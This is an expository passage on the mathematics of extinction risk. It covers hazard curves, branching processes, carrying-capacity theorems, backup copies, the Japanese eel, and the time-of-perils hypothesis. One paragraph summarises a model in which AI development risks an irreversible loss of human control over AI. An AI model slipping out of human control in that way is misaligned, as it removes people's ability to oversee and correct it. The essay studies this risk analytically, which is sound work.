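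To find the constants, the researcher runs a simulation many times, records when each run ends in extinction, and plots −ln(1 − P₀(t)) against time. That quantity is the cumulative hazard, so a constant hazard appears as a straight line. The line's slope is ω₁, and it meets the vertical axis at −ln(c₁) when extended back to time zero.

Gusset and colleagues ran their wild-dog model a thousand times for each of several starting numbers of packs, with eight animals to a pack. With two or more packs, the lines had the same slope, giving a Tₘ of about 320 years, but their intercepts differed. With two or three packs, c₁ was below 1, and with four, establishment was more or less assured. Releasing more than four improved neither establishment nor later persistence. A Tₘ of 320 years implies that even an established population has a 27% chance of extinction within a century. For that chance to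 be 1%, Tₘ would have to be about 10,000 years.

Separating c₁ from Tₘ would matter for a small group of people who survived a global catastrophe. Their risk of extinction in the first years would depend on their numbers and food supply, while their later risk would depend on the world they had to live in. A single average hazard would understate the early risk and overstate the later risk.

Tₘ also avoids a weakness of measures tied to a fixed date. In the simulations by Trouillier and colleagues, the estimated chance of extinction within 100 years was exactly 0 or 1 in 93.6% of the scenarios, so it could not distinguish most of the species from one another. The measures usually ranked species similarly, but the team could not reliably calculate one from another.

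If a population is in its quasi-stationary state and its environment has no trend, the conversion is exact, and the population's chance of surviving to time t is exp(−t/Tₘ). Hartig and Drechsler (2008), in *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning*, point out that for a single species under these conditions, whichever conservation plan gives the better chance of survival at one date gives the better chance at every date. With several species to protect, the best plan can change with the date, even if each species has a constant hazard. To maximise the expected number of surviving species, planners may do best to help the most threatened species over a short time horizon and the most secure one over a longer horizon.

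Humanity is a single species, but its environment has a trend. A hazard of 0.2% a year corresponds to a Tₘ of 500 years, but that figure would describe humanity's prospects only if its weapons, technology and institutions stayed as dangerous as they are now for centuries. If the hazard can change, a plan that makes the next fifty years safer may be better or worse than one that makes later centuries safer, depending on the date at which they are compared.

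## Whether eventual extinction is certain

Whether humanity is certain to die out eventually depends on how the risk of extinction in each period behaves in the very distant future. According to a common argument, the probability of eventual extinction is 1, because even a tiny risk becomes a certainty if people run it often enough. But the size of the risk today isn't enough to establish this.

### The argument from constant risk

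In full, the argument has four premises:

- Extinction is permanent.
- In every century that humanity reaches, it has some chance of dying out.
- That chance never falls below some fixed number greater than zero, such as 0.01%.
- The centuries go on without end.

If the fixed number is ε, the chance of surviving n centuries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. However small ε is, this bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the probability of eventual extinction is 1. Eubanks similarly points out that anything with the same chance of survival every year has zero probability of lasting for ever, unless that chance is exactly 1.

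The argument is valid, but it assumes that the risk per century never falls below some fixed positive number. People often defend only the weaker claim that no century can be perfectly safe. A risk that halves each century, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, is always positive but eventually falls below any fixed positive number. The argument also assumes endless centuries. If the universe eventually becomes uninhabitable, extinction is certain for that reason and the argument is unnecessary.

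The argument has a long history in debates about nuclear war, which need not cause extinction but raises the same mathematical question. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. A player whose revolver has 600 chambers survives, on average, a hundred times as long as one whose revolver has six, but anyone who plays every day eventually dies. Hellman concludes that war would still be inevitable if the number of nuclear weapons were halved.

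He is right about a single cut, which only moves a constant risk to a lower level. Repeated cuts are another matter. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) recounts an argument by supporters of abolition: the odds must turn against us sooner or later, since even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. It is true that the risk would never reach zero, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A yearly risk of 1% that halves every year adds up to only 2% over all time. The article also cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb, in which the risk starts at 1% a year and each year falls to 80% of its previous level. The total is then

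1% × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5%

and the exact probability that war ever happens is slightly lower, at 4.9%.

The article's own objection to the argument is that with wars, unlike coin flips, one outcome changes the odds of the next. For example, nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962. This doesn't affect the product formula for survival, which already uses conditional risks, but it could undermine the assumption of a fixed minimum risk, since people who learn from near misses might keep reducing the risk.

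Even where the argument works, it does not establish a date. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty. A 99% chance of war within ten years requires a yearly risk of 37%. Hellman thought war virtually inevitable over a century, and a 99% chance over that period requires a yearly risk of 4.5%. Neither yearly figure follows from the risk being above zero. These conversions are hard to do by intuition. According to the Strategist article, a 1% chance of war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years, but the correct figure is 87%, and reaching 99% would take about 18,000 years.

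### The finite-sum condition

Suppose that every period risk is below 1. Then humanity has a positive chance of surviving for ever if the sum of the period risks, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, is finite, and no chance if the sum is infinite.

To see why an infinite sum rules out survival, note that 1 − r is never more than exp(−r). Multiplying these factors together gives

S(n) ≤ exp(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ))

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero and takes S(n) with it.

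If the sum of the period risks is finite, the risks after some period add up to less than one half. Cumulative risk is never more than the sum of the period risks, so humanity has a better than even chance of surviving all of those later periods if it reaches them. The chance of reaching them is also positive, because there are finitely many earlier periods and each has a risk below 1. The chance of surviving for ever is the product of these two chances, so it is positive. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is that the cumulative hazard approaches a finite limit H, and the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−H).

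Steel (2014), in *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy*, gives two examples. If the probability of an accident falls each year by 1% of its current value, there is some chance that the accident never happens. If it falls in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the accident is bound to happen eventually. The first decline is slow to begin with, but it is fast enough in the long run that a risk starting at 1% a year leaves a 37% chance that the accident never happens.

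The table compares three illustrative risks that all start at 10% in the first century. One stays constant, one equals 10% divided by the century's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), and one halves every century.

| Centuries survived | Constant 10% | 10% divided by the century's number | 10%, halving every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% | 81% |
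| 1,000 | practically 0% | 47% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 24% | 81% |
| For ever | 0% | 0% | 81% |

The halving risks add up to 20%, and the exact chance of surviving them all is 81.3%. Eubanks offers a useful measure for such cases, which is the number of years at the starting risk that would carry the same total risk as the infinite future. Here that is just under two centuries.

Extinction is certain in the middle column because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the sum grows extremely slowly, so humanity has a 50% chance of lasting about 53,000 years and a 24% chance of lasting 100 million. Its survival probability doesn't fall to 1% until about 5 × 10¹⁹ centuries have passed, which is hundreds of billions of times the current age of the universe. Although extinction is certain, the mean time to extinction is infinite, because the area under the survival curve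 is infinite.

Whether the sum is finite depends only on risks in the distant future. Changing the risks in the first thousand centuries, or the first billion, would make no difference, so no record of past risks can show whether the sum is finite. If eventual extinction isn't certain, the early risks do affect its probability. If the first century's risk were 50% instead of 10% in the halving series, and the later risks stayed the same, the chance of surviving for ever would fall from 81% to 45%.

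Steel also proves a result that he likens to Murphy's Law. Suppose that, however long humanity has already lasted, its chance of dying out at some later time is at least ε. Then eventual extinction is certain. Let E be the eventual extinction probability and F(n) the cumulative risk after n periods. Humanity either dies out within the n periods or survives them and still has a chance of at least ε of dying out later, so

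E ≥ F(n) + (1 − F(n)) × ε

As n grows, F(n) approaches E, so the inequality becomes E ≥ E + (1 − E) × ε, which holds only if E is 1.

This result implies that anyone who puts the probability of eventual extinction at, say, 40% must also believe that humanity's remaining risk over all future time becomes arbitrarily small if humanity lasts long enough. In the halving series, for example, a humanity that survives the first ten centuries has a 0.02% chance of ever dying out. Models with a second absorbing state of lasting safety also have this property, as do models in which a constant risk may turn out to be exactly zero. But someone who thinks that humanity, however long it lasts, will always have at least a one in a million chance of dying out later must accept that extinction is certain.

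### Galton and Watson's mistake

The best-known error about eventual extinction is Francis Galton and the mathematician Henry Watson's wrong answer to a problem about surnames. In 1873 Galton asked what share of surnames would disappear in a colony where fixed proportions of men have zero, one, two, and up to five sons who reach adulthood. Jagers (2011) describes how they made the error in *Extinction, Persistence, and Evolution*.

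Start with one man, and let qₙ be the chance that his surname has died out by generation n. Let p₀ be the chance that a man has no sons, p₁ the chance that he has one, and so on. If the man has k sons, the name is gone by generation n + 1 when each of the k lines has died out within n generations, and the probability of this is qₙ multiplied by itself k times. Averaging over the possible numbers of sons gives

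qₙ₊₁ = p₀ + p₁qₙ + p₂qₙ² + p₃qₙ³ + …

The eventual extinction probability q is the limit of this sequence, so it must satisfy the equation when substituted on both sides. One solution is always q = 1, but if men have more than one son on average, there is a second solution between 0 and 1. The sequence starts at zero and rises to the smaller solution, which is therefore the extinction probability. Galton and Watson saw that q = 1 is always a solution and wrongly concluded that all surnames die out. They added that this might have been expected because nobody can recover a lost surname, but an event can be permanent without being certain to happen.

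Suppose each man has no sons with probability 1/3 and two sons with probability 2/3. The equation is then q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², with solutions 1/2 and 1. The chance that the name has died out is 33% after one generation, 41% after two and 44% after three, and it approaches 50%.

The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé knew the right answer in 1845, but nobody in England had heard of his work. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the Danish actuary Johan Steffensen corrected Galton and Watson's mistake about half a century after it was made. Jagers suspects that Galton and Watson reached the conclusion they expected, since families plainly did die out. In the Swiss city of Berne, 379 of the 487 bourgeois families disappeared between 1583 and 1783.

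A population can grow despite losses on that scale. Jagers uses survival and birth rates for North Atlantic harbour seals under which a female has three daughters on average. A line starting from a single newborn female still has a 65% chance of dying out, mostly because so many seals die before they breed. With ten such females, the chance that every line dies out is 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%. Almost all of the risk of extinction comes while numbers are small, and a line that survives this stage tends to grow exponentially.

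In this theory, then, a population either dies out or grows without limit, unless every individual has exactly one child. Jagers gives a more general version that doesn't require individuals to reproduce independently. It assumes that a population of size x or smaller always has at least some minimum chance of dying out later. This minimum may depend on x, but not on the date or the population's history. A population that doesn't grow without limit must keep returning to some level x or below, and by the reasoning of Steel's Murphy's Law it can't avoid extinction forever. So Galton and Watson were right that extinction is certain for any population that has to stay within bounds, though their argument did not show it.

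### Populations with a soft carrying capacity

Real populations have limited food and space, but the limit is rarely a hard ceiling. Jagers and Zuyev (2020), in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct*, study a population that can exceed its carrying capacity K but tends not to grow while it is above it. They follow the population from one change in size to the next and make two assumptions:

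- Whenever the population is at or above K, the expected value of the next change, given everything that has happened so far, is zero or negative.
- At every step, whatever has happened so far, the chance that the next change is the death of exactly one individual is at least some fixed ε greater than zero.

They also assume that extinction is permanent. They assume nothing about the time between changes, and they allow individuals to affect one another's survival and reproduction in complicated ways. They prove that such a population dies out with probability 1.

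Because the population doesn't tend to grow when it is above K, it always falls back below K eventually. It then has at most K − 1 members, so K − 1 single deaths in a row are enough to wipe it out. The chance of that is at least εᴷ⁻¹. If the population survives, it may climb back to K, but it must then fall below K again and face the same risk. The probability of surviving k visits below K is at most (1 − εᴷ⁻¹)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k increases.

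Jagers and Zuyev's *Amendment* (2021) weakens the second assumption. The weaker version requires only that, whenever a population is below K, its next change has a probability of at least ε of being a decrease of any size.

No version of the theorem can drop the fixed ε entirely. Jagers and Zuyev point out that if the last individual's chance of dying falls fast enough over time, which is the finite-sum condition again, the population may survive for ever even though extinction remains possible at every step. Under the theorem, a species confined to one planet can therefore avoid eventual extinction only by becoming safer and safer without end. Whether humanity could do that is a question about technology and institutions rather than population biology.

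The proof also shows that the theorem implies little about timing. With K = 100 and ε = 1/2, the guaranteed chance of extinction on each visit is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. The true chance may be much higher, depending on whether the population tends to grow when it is below K. If it tends neither to grow nor to shrink, it dies out after about K visits on average. If it tends to grow, it has to fall to zero against that tendency, and each extra individual it must lose multiplies the chance by a further factor below 1.

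A simple random walk illustrates the difference. Suppose a population changes by one individual at a time and starts at 99, just below its capacity of 100. If births and deaths are equally likely, it has a 1 in 100 chance of dying out before it returns to capacity. If 60% of the changes are births, the chance is about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁷. Doubling the capacity from 50 to 100 doubles the expected number of visits to capacity before extinction in the first case and multiplies it by about 640 million in the second. Jagers and Zuyev find that the waiting time to extinction grows exponentially with capacity in this way whenever the population's tendency to grow while below capacity stays above some minimum and single changes have a maximum size.

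*On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner, 2014) gives a lower bound on the time to extinction in a model where each individual leaves either two offspring or none. The chance of leaving two is K/(K + z), where z is the population size and K is the carrying capacity, so the population tends to grow when it is below K and shrink when it is above. If it starts at or above K/2, the mean time before it first falls to K/2 is at least exp(K/96) generations. For a capacity of only 1,000, that is about 33,000 generations. The paper prints 20,000, which doesn't match its formula. Once the population has left the neighbourhood of K for good, its final decline is comparatively short, taking a time proportional to the logarithm of K.

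For a carrying capacity of billions, the formula gives waiting times until extinction with tens of millions of digits. Hamza and colleagues conclude that the real dangers to a large population are trends and changing environments, which their model leaves out.

### Backup copies

Backup copies can also keep the sum of the risks finite. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an entity that can copy itself to different places. In each unit of time, every copy independently has the same chance μ of perishing, and the survivors then replace any lost copies. All N copies perish in the same unit of time with probability μᴺ, so the chance of surviving forever is the product of 1 − μᴺ over all units of time.

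A fixed number of copies doesn't help in the long run, because μᴺ is then only a smaller constant risk. The number has to keep growing, but it can grow very slowly. Eubanks shows that adding one copy a year is enough. If each copy has a 50% chance of perishing every year, and the owner starts with one and adds one a year, the chance that the copies never all perish is 29%.

Sandberg and Armstrong show that logarithmic growth can also be enough. Suppose N is the logarithm of t to some base a. Then μᴺ equals t to the power −b, where b = ln(1/μ)/ln(a). The sum of these risks is finite if b is greater than 1, that is, if a is less than 1/μ.

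Suppose μ is 10% a year. With 1 + log₁₀(t) copies, the risk of losing everything in year t is 10% divided by t. This is the series in the middle column of the table, so eventual loss is certain. With 1 + 2 log₁₀(t) copies, rounded up to a whole number, the risk is at most 10% divided by t², and the chance of lasting forever is at least 84%. After a billion years, the first plan has ten copies and the second has nineteen.

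Copying is even more effective if the danger to each copy is already falling. A single copy that faces a risk of 10%/t in year t is certain to perish eventually. If there are two independent copies, and each is replaced from the other when it fails, the probability that both perish in year t is only 1%/t², which gives the pair a 98% chance of lasting forever.

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently, though some correlation does little harm. If half of the copies always share the same fate and the rest are independent, the owner needs about twice as many, and that number still grows only logarithmically. But a risk common to all the copies makes their eventual loss certain if it never falls towards zero, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common-mode risks to dominate in practice. Some come from the copying system, which might fail to detect a loss or might restore a faulty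 copy. Several independent systems can guard against that, but they add complexity. Other risks come from outside, such as Eubanks's example of a giant comet, which would destroy every copy on the planet at once.

Physics also limits the number of copies. Nothing travels faster than light, so the copies must lie within an expanding sphere, and their number can grow no faster than the cube of time. The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put new material out of reach, and the number will then stop growing. Matter may also become too unstable to store information, a common-mode risk that would affect every copy. Sandberg and Armstrong therefore don't claim that copying can guarantee survival forever. Their result is more useful over long but finite periods, when a few well-separated copies can greatly reduce the risk. For humanity, a copy would have to be something like a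 settlement that could survive and rebuild without Earth's help, and the calculation would apply only to dangers that strike one settlement at a time.

### A random walk with drift

Biologists who estimate extinction risk from population counts often use a model with no carrying capacity. They treat the logarithm of population size as a random walk that changes by μ each year on average, with variance σ² (this μ is separate from the μ in the copying model). The walk never takes the population exactly to zero, so they define extinction as falling to a threshold nₑ, such as a single individual. The distance from the present population n₀ to the threshold is x = ln(n₀/nₑ).

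If the drift is zero or negative, the population is certain to reach the threshold eventually. If the drift is positive, the chance that it ever does so is

exp(−2μx/σ²)

which is exp(−2 × drift × distance / variance) in words. The exponential form follows from a simple argument. To fall by a distance of 2, the log population must first fall by 1 and then by another 1. The two falls are equally likely, so the chance of falling by 2 is the square of the chance of falling by 1. More drift makes each unit of distance harder to fall, and more variance makes it easier.

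*Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (Hakoyama, 2025) gives an example of a population of 100 with an extinction threshold of 1 and a drift and variance both equal to 0.1 a year. The logarithmic distance to the threshold is ln(100), or about 4.6, and the probability of eventual extinction is 1 in 10,000. Two thirds of that probability falls within the first 50 years. A population that survives this period has usually grown far beyond the threshold, so its remaining risk is very small. This fits the general theory, in which the only alternative to extinction is unlimited growth.

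If the average population grows at a rate r, the drift is lower, at r − σ²/2. With r at 4% a year and σ² at 0.1, the average population grows exponentially, but the drift is −1% a year and extinction is certain. A few very lucky histories raise the average while nearly all the others decline.

With zero drift, extinction is certain but can take a very long time. A population of 100 with the same variance as in Hakoyama's example has a 35% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 12% chance of lasting 10,000. Its mean time to extinction is infinite.

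### The Japanese eel

Hakoyama applies this model to the Japanese eel, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has listed as Endangered since 2014. The IUCN based the listing on Red List criterion A, which concerns how far a population has declined. Criterion E instead uses the estimated probability of extinction. A species qualifies for a category if it meets any one of the criteria.

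Hakoyama used two national records of Japanese catches from 1957 to 2020. One covers glass eels, the young that arrive from the sea, and the other covers the older yellow and silver eels caught inland. The estimated drift is −0.052 a year for glass eels and −0.059 for the older eels, so the typical catch halves about every 12 or 13 years. The table compares the estimated extinction probabilities with the criterion E thresholds in the guidelines of the IUCN (2024).

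| Category | Criterion E threshold | Horizon for the eel | Estimate from glass eels | Estimate from older eels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | At least 50% within 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | 25.5 years | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Endangered | At least 20% within 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer | 42.5 years | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁶ | 9 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Vulnerable | At least 10% within 100 years | 100 years | 3 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

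The horizons based on generations are capped at 100 years. The guidelines exclude humans, but a species with a constant 20% risk of extinction per century would count as Vulnerable under criterion E.

For the older eels, the top of the 95% confidence interval for extinction risk over a century is 0.4%, far below the 10% threshold. The risk is low because the inland catch would have to shrink by a factor of about 300,000 to reach the extinction threshold, which would take about 210 years on average at the estimated drift. Hakoyama argues that measures of decline systematically overstate extinction risk in large populations, and that listings based on them can draw effort away from species in more danger.

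A figure like 4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰ isn't credible as a literal probability. It comes from the extreme tail of a normal distribution, and the model leaves out rare catastrophes, special dangers at low numbers and sudden changes in the trend, omissions that Hakoyama acknowledges as limitations. Even a one in a million chance that the model is badly wrong would matter far more than the calculated probability. The conclusion that the eel falls short of the criterion E thresholds is much more reliable than the exact numbers, because those thresholds are so high. The eel can also be doing badly even if its extinction risk is low. Under the same model, the typical inland catch a century from now would be about 0.3% of its present size, and conservationists may reasonably want to prevent that whether or not the species survives it.

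Because both estimated drifts are negative, the eel's eventual extinction probability in this model is 1. But the confidence interval for the glass-eel drift runs from −0.124 to 0.020. If the true value were 0.020 and the variance were as estimated, the chance of ever reaching the threshold would be about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. So 64 years of data are not enough to determine whether the eel is certain to die out or almost certain never to, even though the modelled risk over the next century is tiny across the whole interval.

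The certainty of eventual extinction is therefore almost no guide to the risk by any particular date. Taken at face value, the estimates for the older eels imply that extinction is eventually certain, but that its probability in the next hundred years is only 4 × 10⁻⁸. If humanity's risk were 10% over the same hundred years and halved every century after that, humanity would have an 81% chance of never dying out, but its risk over those first hundred years would be more than two million times that of the eels.

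## How risk may change over time

The chance of surviving to a given date depends on the hazard at every moment before it, so a model of extinction needs a hazard curve, which shows how the hazard changes over time. Anders Sandberg's memo *Survivorship curves and existential risk* compares the main possibilities. Sandberg doubts that anyone knows enough to draw up a mortality table for humanity, and he uses the curves mainly to draw qualitative conclusions.

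The shapes are easiest to tell apart when survival probability is plotted on a logarithmic scale, because the curve's steepness at each moment is then the hazard.

| Hazard | Survival curve on a logarithmic scale | Can humanity survive for ever? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A straight line downwards | No |
| Rising | Steeper and steeper | No |
| Falling | Flatter and flatter | Only if the hazard falls fast enough |
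| A single spike | A sudden drop, with the slope otherwise unchanged | Depends on the hazard after the spike |
| High, then low | A steep line, a bend, then a shallow line | Only if the later hazard also falls fast enough towards zero |

"Fast enough" refers to the finite-sum condition: the total hazard over all future time must be finite.

Sandberg derives the constant hazard from a simple model of disasters. If disasters strike at a steady rate and each has the same chance of killing everyone, the hazard is the rate multiplied by that chance, whatever the sizes of the smaller disasters. This assumes that the population recovers fully between disasters. If recovery is slow, a second disaster may strike while the population is still small, which raises the hazard. But over periods much longer than the recovery time, the survival curve is still close to exponential.

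### State risks and transition risks

A state risk lasts as long as some condition lasts, such as humanity's exposure to asteroids and supernovas (Sandberg's examples). Humanity faces a transition risk once, while passing through a change such as the introduction of a dangerous technology, so the risk appears as a spike on the hazard curve. If the transition has a 10% chance of causing extinction, it multiplies the survival probability at every later date by 0.9. If the timing of the transition is uncertain, the survival probability falls gradually instead of suddenly, but by the same total amount.

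Permanent cuts in a state risk do more good the earlier they come. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year, which gives humanity an 81.9% chance of surviving the next century. Halving the hazard now raises that chance to 90.5%, but halving it in fifty years raises it only to 86.1%. The later cut would have to eliminate the hazard to match the early one. The early cut does more because it lowers the risk for more years, so a cut that lasts only ten years has the same effect on the chance of surviving the century whichever ten years it covers.

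The date of a transition doesn't affect the chance of surviving to a later time if its danger and the hazard after it stay the same. For example, humanity is equally likely to survive to year 500 whether a transition with a 10% risk of extinction happens in year 50 or year 450. But the later date gives humanity more time before the danger, so Sandberg suggests that people may want to postpone such transitions indefinitely.

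He makes an exception for transitions that reduce a state risk. Suppose a transition carries a 10% risk of extinction but would permanently remove a state risk of 0.2% a year. The chance of surviving both risks is 90% if the transition happens now and 74% if it happens in a century. Delay might make the transition safer, but a wait of more than 53 years would lower the chance of survival even if it made the transition completely safe, because the cumulative state risk over those years would exceed 10%.

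*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction, which Gan credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to AI development. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. "State hazard" accumulates with each month that an AI model of a given capability is in use, and "step hazard" with each unit of capability that developers add, however quickly they add it. Slower development therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it can lower the total only if people use the extra time to make later models safer. In Gan's numerical scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It falls to 8% if a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, assuming the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Nobody has measured how productive such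 research is, and Gan treats this as the central unknown.

### Steadily rising and falling hazards

The Weibull distribution describes hazards that change as a power of time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/a)ᵏ)

h(t) = (k/a) × (t/a)ᵏ⁻¹

The constant a sets the timescale, and k determines whether the hazard rises (k above 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or falls (k below 1). (The memo misprints the survival formula by putting the exponent k outside the exponential, which would make every curve an ordinary exponential.) The table shows three illustrative curves, each with a 10% risk in the first century.

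| Centuries survived | Falling hazard (k = ½) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 79% | 59% | 7% |
| 10 | 72% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 1,000 | 4% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Extinction is eventually certain in all three columns, because (t/a)ᵏ grows without limit for any positive k. A hazard that falls as a power of time in this way only delays extinction.

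Fossils provide evidence on whether species become more or less likely to die out as they age. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that the extinction rate stays constant within a family of organisms, though it differs between families. Sandberg cites one exception among the foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells. For species from the last 66 million years, a Weibull curve with k of about 1.2 fits better than an exponential. The hazard rises from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 for one that has lasted 40 million. Other data weakly suggest that extinction rates among marine plankton slow slightly. The records are biased, and the effect of a species' age is hard to separate from changes in the extinction rate over geological time. Sandberg concludes that natural species survival is roughly exponential.

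These exceptions hardly matter for humanity's next few centuries. On the foraminifera curve, the hazard for a 300,000-year-old species would rise by less than 1% over the next 10,000 years. If humanity's hazard is changing noticeably from one century to the next, the cause must be something other than the ordinary ageing of species.

Population growth is one possible reason for extinction risk to fall. In another of Sandberg's models, large disasters are rarer than small ones according to a power law, and the population grows exponentially. The chance of a disaster large enough to kill everyone then falls exponentially too. Some populations die out early, and many of the rest grow essentially for ever. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and fell by 1% a year, the total hazard over all time would be about 0.1, giving a 90% chance of permanent survival. But the argument fails if disasters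 grow along with the population, as a disease might when there are more people to spread it.

### More people able to end civilisation

But new technology could raise the hazard. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models a world in which a growning number of people can each cause a catastrophe alone. He studies the loss of a civilisation's ability to communicate across interstellar space, though he notes that complete extinction could be the endpoint instead.

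The basic model has two parameters. E is the number of people, groups or states that possess the means to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. They act independently, and the first use always succeeds. The chance that civilisation survives y years is then

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P). For actors with unequal probabilities, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) replaces the single factor with a product over groups. When the probabilities are small, only their sum matters, so one actor with a 1% yearly chance adds as much risk as 100,000 actors with a chance of one in ten million each.

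To estimate how many people might soon have the necessary skills, Sotos counted people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques. About 1.5 million did so between 2008 and 2015, and roughly 180,000 of them wrote at least five articles. He thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. With P at one in ten million, the median survival time would then be about 700 years, but the cumulative risk would reach 1% in only ten years.

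If E grows by a fraction g each year, the hazard grows exponentially. What matters is the total exposure, the number of actors added up over the years. It is E × y when the number is constant and E × (e^(gy) − 1)/g when it grows from E. Setting the two equal gives the rule for converting a median:

median with growth = ln(1 + g × median without growth) / g

If the median is 600 years with a constant number of actors, growth of 1% a year in that number shortens it to ln(7)/0.01, or about 195 years, which Sotos rounds to 190. By then there are seven times as many actors as at the start.

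When the hazard grows exponentially, making each actor less dangerous has little effect on the median. Cutting P to a tenth would raise the median from 600 to 6,000 years if the number of actors is constant, but only from 195 to 411 years if the number grows by 1% a year. Another tenfold cut would raise the median with growth to 640 years. In the near term, growth makes almost no difference. At the original value of P, the cumulative risk reaches 1% after 8.7 years if the number is constant and 8.3 years if it grows.

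A person's risk of death follows nearly the same curve, but doubles about every eight years instead of every 69. However, human ageing has a biological cause, which endless growth in the number of dangerous actors lacks. Sotos calls the exponential model nonsensical over long periods, and marks his results as doubtful once the number of actors has grown a millionfold.

Better defences could also reduce E, since it counts only actors whose attack would succeed. Sotos replies that attackers may find new methods as fast as defenders counter the old ones, and that a vaccine protects nobody until it reaches the population. The model also ignores the possibility that failed attacks might prompt people to restrict the technology. No data support the value of P, the model's most important parameter, so Sotos's results are better evidence of how fast the risk from a spreading danger could accumulate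 than of how long civilisation will last.

### The time of perils

Many people who think the risk is high today expect it to fall later. The time-of-perils hypothesis says that the risk is high for a limited period and very low afterwards, if humanity survives. In its simplest form, the period risk is r for the first N centuries and ℓ in every later century, with ℓ much smaller than r. The chance of surviving n centuries, where n is at least N, is

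S(n) = (1 − r)ᴺ × (1 − ℓ)ⁿ⁻ᴺ

Like all period risks, r and ℓ are conditional on survival to the start of the century.

*Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, describes the later risk, ℓ, as below 1% per century. The table shows what different values of ℓ imply after two centuries at 20% per century.

| Later risk per century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving a million years |
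|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | practically 0% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 24% |
| 0.0001% | 64% | 63% |

In all three rows, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through the dangerous period. But if the later risk is 1%, it can then expect to survive only about another 10,000 years, which is short compared with the futures many supporters of the hypothesis have in mind.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the time of perils as a period in which engineered pandemics add extra risk each year. The period lasts only as long as present scientific and economic conditions do. Another kind of catastrophe could end those conditions, or AI could transform the economy. The paper assumes that the chance of such a change is the same every year, so the period has an expected length but no fixed end.

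An average period risk can't describe a curve like this. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next ten centuries and zero afterwards. The average over a million centuries is two in a million per century. The table compares that curve with a constant risk of two in a million per century, and with a curve in which the ten dangerous centuries come last.

| Period risk | Alive after ten centuries | Alive after a million centuries | Average chance of being alive over the million centuries |
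|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for ten centuries, then zero | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Two in a million throughout | 99.998% | 14% | 43% |
| Zero, then 20% in the last ten centuries | 100% | 11% | practically 100% |

The chances of surviving to the end of the period are similar, but humanity's expected lifetime within it is about four times as long in the second row as in the first, and more than nine times as long in the third. The 11% and 14% would be identical if the curves had the same average hazard instead of the same average period risk.

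### Why wealth might lower the risk

The time of perils needs some reason for the risk to fall. Two economic models provide one, based on how much safety people want as they become richer. In Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard of existential catastrophe depends on total consumption, C, and total output of safety goods, Q:

h = b × C^ε / Q^β

Safety goods include anything that reduces the danger, such as pollution controls or better containment in laboratories. The constant b sets the overall level of the hazard, ε measures how strongly consumption raises it, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. Suppose society always puts the same share of its workers and scientists into safety, so that consumption and safety goods grow at the same rate. Growth then lowers the hazard exponentially if β is larger than ε, and raises it without limit if ε is larger.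 Aschenbrenner thinks the second case is more likely, because the danger appears to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has probably risen.

A society can respond by increasing the share of workers and scientists devoted to safety. In the model, a planner chooses this share to maximise the welfare of a public that cares less about the future than the present. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. The planner therefore moves workers and scientists into safety, and the hazard, which rises at first, eventually falls. Aschenbrenner calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that some economists find in pollution as countries grow richer.

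In his simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year and rises for centuries before it falls. Given survival to today, humanity has a 19.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever. That corresponds to a total future hazard of about 1.6, equivalent to about 1,600 years at today's level. If the population grows at 2% instead of 1% for thirty years, the hazard is higher at first, but the extra wealth makes it start falling sooner, and the chance of long-run survival rises to 20.8%. A temporary boom followed by an equal slowdown lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, because it raises the hazard for a while without making society permanently richer.

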